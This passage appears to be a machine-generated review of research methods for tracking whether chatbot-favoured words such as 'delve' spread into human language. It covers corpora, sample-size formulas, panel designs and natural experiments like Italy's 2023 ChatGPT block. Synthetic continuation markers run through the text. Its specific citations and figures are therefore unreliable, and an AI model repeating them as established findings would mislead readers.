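These experiments probably overstate what has happened to published writing so far, because every text in them went through a model. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) makes this point about its own results. Traces of an author's native language in scientific abstracts faded more when a model rewrote every abstract than they had between the periods before and after chatbots appeared.

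### Dated baselines and rater records

An archive of human text from before ChatGPT can also prevent the confusion in the human-likeness example if evaluators test every model against both the archive and recent text and report the scores separately. The score against the archive shows whether the model has changed, and the gap between the scores shows how much the human sample has changed, but averaging the scores would hide both.

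Developers can do something similar with ratings by asking people to judge some of the same old answers every year. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this, using votes on other unchanged models to estimate each month's drift. With that correction, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19. This method corrects for a general rise in standards, but correcting for a change in taste for particular words would require old answers that differ in those words.

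Each rating also needs a date and a record of which chatbots the rater uses, how often, and whether the rater used one for the task. Answers to the last question aren't very reliable. Nobody in Xu and Malkin's Prolific groups admitted using AI, not even the people whose pasting had raised suspicion. Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking each worker's record across many studies, which makes sense because so few people account for most of the assisted work.

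Removing raters who use chatbots every day but make every choice unaided would leave a sample unlike the public that uses the model. Anderson and colleagues note that "misalignment" becomes ambiguous when a model's habits match the preferences of its raters but not those of its users. If developers report the preferences of heavy and light chatbot users separately, they can at least see whether the two groups want different prose before deciding which to follow.

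## Corpora and study designs that could track the change

Hardly any corpus records how much each person uses a chatbot, which researchers need to know to compare heavy and light users. Most of the corpora used so far had other purposes, such as training translation software or publishing research.

Linguists also have their own corpora. The Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA) and the British National Corpus (BNC) are balanced reference corpora, which mix conversation, fiction, news and other kinds of text in planned proportions. In sociolinguistic interviews, like those in Montreal, researchers record people talking at length and note their age, work and background. The table compares these with the main alternatives, including WMT News Crawl, the source of the news text in 34 languages, and ParlaMint, a collection of European parliamentary debates.

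| Source | Time span | Access | Who produced the text? | Social information | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2008 to now | Free | Unknown | Almost none | Public pages, many of them old |
| WMT News Crawl | 2007 to at least 2024 | Free | Unknown | None | Changing mix of news sites |
| arXiv and medRxiv | 1991 and 2019 to now | Free | Named authors, unknown AI help | Names and subject | Academic prose, much of it edited by chatbots |
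| ParlaMint | Mostly 2015 to mid-2022 | Free | Named speakers, some reading scripts | Gender, party, role | Politicians, tidied transcripts |
| Podcasts | 2017 to April 2026 in the largest study | Public audio, few shareable transcripts | Mostly people talking freely | Little | Confident public speakers |
| COCA | 1990 to 2019 | Free searches, paid download | People | Kind of text | Ends before ChatGPT |
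| BNC and its 2014 spoken successor | Mostly early 1990s; 2012 to 2016 | Free for research | People | Age, gender and region for many speakers | British, and ends before ChatGPT |
| Sociolinguistic interviews | Varies by project | Usually restricted | People, recorded in person | Detailed | Small samples, careful speech |

The corpora with the best information about people mostly end before ChatGPT, and the ones that continue past it tend to have the worst.

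### Collections that are still growing

Common Crawl publishes a new crawl roughly every month, but it doesn't visit the same websites each time. *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2025) reports 2.16 billion pages from 46 million hosts, which are roughly individual websites. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. The number of hosts fell by about an eighth while the number of pages barely changed, and that alone could shift word frequencies.

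Bestvater and colleagues point out that pages behind paywalls or logins are probably under-represented too. Some publishers have also sent legal opt-out requests, which Common Crawl lists in a public registry. If professional publishers leave and small businesses stay, the crawl could seem to contain more AI-written text because it has lost edited human prose.

News Crawl is slower to update. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* stops at 2024 because the 2025 files were not yet stable across languages. The data list for WMT (2026), an annual machine translation conference, still names files from 2023. WMT (2024) offers versions with whole documents only for German, Czech and English. In other languages, researchers get only individual sentences, so they can't check whether two marker words came from the same article.

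Preprint servers are up to date and list each paper's authors and date, so researchers can follow one author for years. The records that Hubarava and Ineichen used contain a title, an abstract, a date and subject labels, but nothing about AI use. Because so many authors now use chatbots, preprints work well for studying model-written text but poorly for studying people's own habits.

### Parliaments

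ParlaMint, a collection of parliamentary debates hosted by the Slovenian language data archive CLARIN.SI, contains more than 1.2 billion words from 29 European countries and regions. Some of its corpora also give speakers' years of birth, according to CLARIN's *Multilingual comparable corpora of parliamentary debates ParlaMint 5.0*, so a researcher could compare age groups. But most of the corpora stop in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, so researchers would have to collect later debates from each parliament to measure any change.

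For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) collected newer material from Britain and Sweden. They chose written statements and motions instead of debates, partly because it is hard to make a model imitate spontaneous speech when training a detector. Their detector flagged at least one paragraph in 2.4% of British statements from 2021 and 15.5% of those from the first four months of 2026. For Swedish motions, the share rose from 1.0% in the 2021–2022 session to 9.4% in 2025–2026. None of the texts disclosed AI use.

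Some of the British increase may not come from chatbots. The share had already reached 3.5% in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Suvanto and colleagues also trained the British detector on output from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, which are newer than the chatbots people used in 2023. If the detector missed text from those older models, the later rise would look steeper than it was. Still, the increase is large enough that it is risky to assume politicians chose the words in statements published under their names.

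Changes in data collection can also create false trends. Czuma left out an older source of congressional press releases because the collection switched sources around 2020.

### Why wordfreq stopped

Combining several sources can reduce the effect of an unusual one. Speer's free software library *wordfreq* does this for more than 40 languages, using eight kinds of text, including Wikipedia, film subtitles, news and Reddit. For each word, it drops the highest and lowest frequencies and averages the rest. The data stop around 2021, and Speer announced in 2024 that there would be no more updates.

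In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer gives several reasons for ending the updates. Model-written text had polluted the web pages the project relied on. Twitter, now X, no longer offered its raw data, and Reddit had begun selling archives that used to be free. Speer also no longer wanted to do work that could benefit generative AI, or that people might confuse with it.

Speer doubts that "anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans". That doubt is well founded for web text, though podcasts do offer some reliable information. Dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging protects against one polluted source, but not once chatbots have affected the web, Wikipedia and news together. The existing data also don't represent a single year, since the news text includes a 2014 collection and the book frequencies come from a 2012 release.

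### How much text one word needs

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in a word's frequency at the usual 5% significance level. If each use of the word is independent of the others, the number of occurrences needed in each period is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.2)² ≈ 470

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. At 3 uses per million words, roughly the rate of "delve" in science and technology podcasts before 2022, finding 470 occurrences requires about 157 million words per period. The formula treats the two counts as equal, so it slightly overestimates the number of words needed. Allowing for the larger second count lowers the figure to about 144 million.

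Anderson and colleagues had about 11 million words per period. With that much, a true 47% rise in "delve" would have only about a 40% chance of reaching significance, and an 80% chance would require a rise of around 85%. The lack of a significant result for "delve" is therefore very weak evidence that nothing changed. More common words need less text, about 25 million words per period for "crucial" and 12 million for "significant". Even if COCA had kept growing by roughly 25 million words a year, each period would need more than six years of text to settle whether "delve" rose.

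In practice the uses aren't independent, because some people say "delve" much more often than others. This multiplies the required number of occurrences by about

1 + m × v²

Here m is the average number of uses per speaker, and v is the standard deviation of speakers' underlying rates divided by their mean. With two uses per speaker and a v of 1, the required corpus size triples to about 470 million words. Short recordings of many people are therefore better than long recordings of a few. Recording the same people in both periods also helps, because their stable habits cancel out.

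Counting a group of words together needs far less text. Before 2022, the 20 marker words together occurred about 214 times per million words in the podcasts, so detecting a 20% rise in their total would take about 2.2 million words per period, before allowing for clustering. But half of those occurrences come from "significant" and the noun and adjective "potential", so the result would depend heavily on two ordinary words.

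### A panel with measured AI use

A study to separate the four explanations would start by building word lists. Whenever a company released a major model, researchers would run it on a fixed set of prompts and rank the words in its output by log prevalence ratio. They would match each marker with a control word that the model uses about as often as people do, and that has the same part of speech, a similar frequency and a similar earlier trend.

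Researchers would finalize both lists before collecting language from participants. They should keep the lists private until the study ends, because publicity may have discouraged people from using "realm" and "intricate". They could deposit a sealed, dated copy with a registry to prove that they hadn't changed the words.

The panel could consist of 1,000 adults, including some who never use chatbots. Participants would share their chatbot histories, as the Prolific workers did for Sehgal and colleagues, since people's own reports of AI use are unreliable. Researchers could then count how often each person had seen each marker word in a chatbot's replies, which is a much better measure of exposure than whether someone uses ChatGPT every day. They would still miss the marker words that participants read in colleagues' emails or on the web.

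Every six months, each participant would provide ordinary writing, such as sent emails, written with whatever tools they normally use. They would also write an essay on a set topic without AI, using software that logs their keystrokes. The log would show whether a paragraph appeared gradually, with pauses and corrections, or all at once. It couldn't reliably detect someone retyping an answer from a phone, so at least some participants should write under supervision.

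Each participant would also spend half an hour in unscripted conversation with another participant. An interviewer who said "delve" could prompt a participant to say it, so pairing participants is safer, although they may still copy each other. Adding new people at each wave would help show whether taking part in the study had changed the original panel.

If each person speaks about 2,250 words in half an hour, the conversations would produce 2.25 million words per wave. At podcast rates, that would include about 480 uses of the 20 marker words, just enough to detect a 20% rise across the whole panel. Detecting a 20-point gap between heavy and light users in the growth of marker-word use would take about four times as much speech. Everyday conversation probably contains fewer formal words than podcasts.

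Asking people to choose between alternatives would use their time better. If participants choose the model's word 10% of the time at first, detecting a rise to 12% takes about 3,800 independent choices per wave, or roughly four per person. The picture game in Yakura and colleagues' experiment shows how to get people to make such choices aloud without mentioning the words to them.

The four explanations make different predictions about such a panel.

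| Explanation | Ordinary writing | Unaided writing and speech | Relation to AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model wrote or edited the text | Marker words rise | No change | Rise occurs among people who write with AI |
| People took the word up from models | Marker words rise | Marker words rise | People who saw a word more often adopt it more |
| The word was rising anyway | Rise continues its earlier trend | Same | Similar among users and non-users |
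| The topics or writers changed | Changes only if a participant's subjects change | No change on set topics | None |

If a word rises by 30% in emails and 10% in supervised essays, model editing and uptake may both have contributed.

Second-hand uptake would be harder to recognise. If people who never use chatbots learn "delve" from people who do, its use will rise in both groups, as it would if the word were already coming into fashion. Random assignment would give a clearer answer for direct exposure. Researchers could extend the picture experiment from minutes to several months by randomly assigning each participant a chatbot that uses one of two synonyms more often.

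### Difference-in-differences

Without random assignment, researchers could use the method that Lin and colleagues applied to abstracts, and compare the change among heavy users with the change among light users:

effect = (heavy users after − heavy users before) − (light users after − light users before)

If heavy users go from 200 to 260 marker words per million and light users go from 180 to 200, the estimated effect is 60 − 20, or 40 per million. Subtracting the light users' change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fashion for those words.

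The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if chatbots had affected neither. But heavy users may have jobs in which formal language was already spreading faster, in which case researchers would mistake that difference for an effect of chatbots. Researchers usually check whether the groups changed at the same rate for several periods beforehand. This check can reveal a bad comparison but can't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel.

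A panel that starts now would have no recordings from before ChatGPT, so it could check for parallel trends only before some later event, such as a model update. Participants' old emails could provide an earlier baseline for writing, but few people have comparable recordings of their conversations.

Trends can also be parallel on one scale and not on another. If two groups start at 100 and 200 uses per million and both grow by 10%, subtracting the raw changes gives a false effect of 10 uses per million. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. Subtraction can also remove part of a real effect if light users pick up words from heavy users, because the light users' change then includes some of that effect.

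### Natural experiments

Model updates are probably the most useful natural experiments, because the company chooses the date and many users get the new version at once. When OpenAI gave free users GPT-4o in May 2024, people began to see some words less often without having chosen to. Researchers could apply difference-in-differences to groups of words instead of groups of people, comparing how the same people's use changed for words the new model had largely dropped and for words it used as often as before.

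The comparison needs a long follow-up and words that, unlike "delve", few people associate with AI. Yakura and colleagues tested every month as a possible starting date and found that podcasters' use of marker words accelerated most from September 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release. People may respond just as slowly when a model stops using a word.

Differences in access between countries are less helpful, because official access is a poor guide to actual use. OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but people can use other chatbots or get round a block, and Lin and colleagues found that Chinese authors' English abstracts changed more than those of American and British authors. A single employer that gave chatbots to different offices at different times would allow a better comparison, provided that it didn't start with the most enthusiastic offices.

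Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT seems to offer a cleaner case. OpenAI blocked Italian users at the end of March 2023, after the country's data protection authority intervened over privacy concerns, and restored access on 28 April. Four weeks is too short to expect people to lose words they had already adopted, and anyone with a virtual private network could still reach ChatGPT. The block could be more useful for detecting text pasted from chatbots. If model-favoured words became less common in Italian social media posts in April and recovered in May, while their equivalents in Spanish posts didn't follow that pattern, chatbots were probably writing some of the Italian posts.

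That test would need dated text from a single month, about 157 million words of it for a word that occurs 3 times per million words. News Crawl can't isolate April 2023 because its sentences are shuffled in yearly files, and academic papers take too long to be published.

### Languages other than English

Many languages don't have enough text to follow rare words. Juzek used at most 3 million sentences per language and year, or about 140 million words for each two-year period. That is roughly the minimum for detecting a 20% rise in a word that occurs 3 times per million words, and the smaller collections are well below it.

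Processing errors are also more common. Juzek had to leave out Hungarian because stray web code in the files looked like growth in word use. The software that splits text into words and finds their dictionary forms may be less reliable for Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, and for languages with many word endings, such as Korean. A researcher should check a sample by hand in each language before trusting a trend.

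Detectors don't transfer easily between languages either. The second detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught 15.1% of the model-written examples in languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages. Suvanto and colleagues knew of no public detector trained only on Swedish and had to build their own.

A multilingual panel would avoid much of this, because researchers would know how each text was produced. Each language would need its own word list, and also its own dates, since Korean abstracts changed later than English ones. Bilingual participants would be especially useful for studying whether uptake crosses languages. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot mainly in English might start using expressions similar to the chatbot's in their Korean conversations.

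### Privacy and consent

Chatbot histories can contain medical questions, work secrets and details about other people. Keystroke logs can capture passwords, so the software should record only what participants type in the essay window. Emails and conversations also involve people outside the study, so researchers would need to get those people's consent or delete their words.

Software on participants' own devices could count the marker words and send only the totals. That would protect privacy well, but nobody could go back and count the marker words of a model released a year later. Saving a count of every word would mostly solve this for vocabulary, but rare names could identify people, and studying grammar requires whole sentences. A secure archive that approved researchers can search but not download would be a reasonable compromise. For podcasts, the restriction is copyright. Anderson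 and colleagues can share only short excerpts of their transcripts, so anyone repeating the study has to obtain the episodes again.

Participants who know which words are being studied may avoid them. Researchers could explain that they are studying everyday language and chatbot use, withhold the word lists until the end, and then let people withdraw their data. The consent form should state whether anyone may train a model on the recordings. Verified human speech and writing would be valuable to AI developers, and some people would take part only if the archive kept their contributions out of training data.
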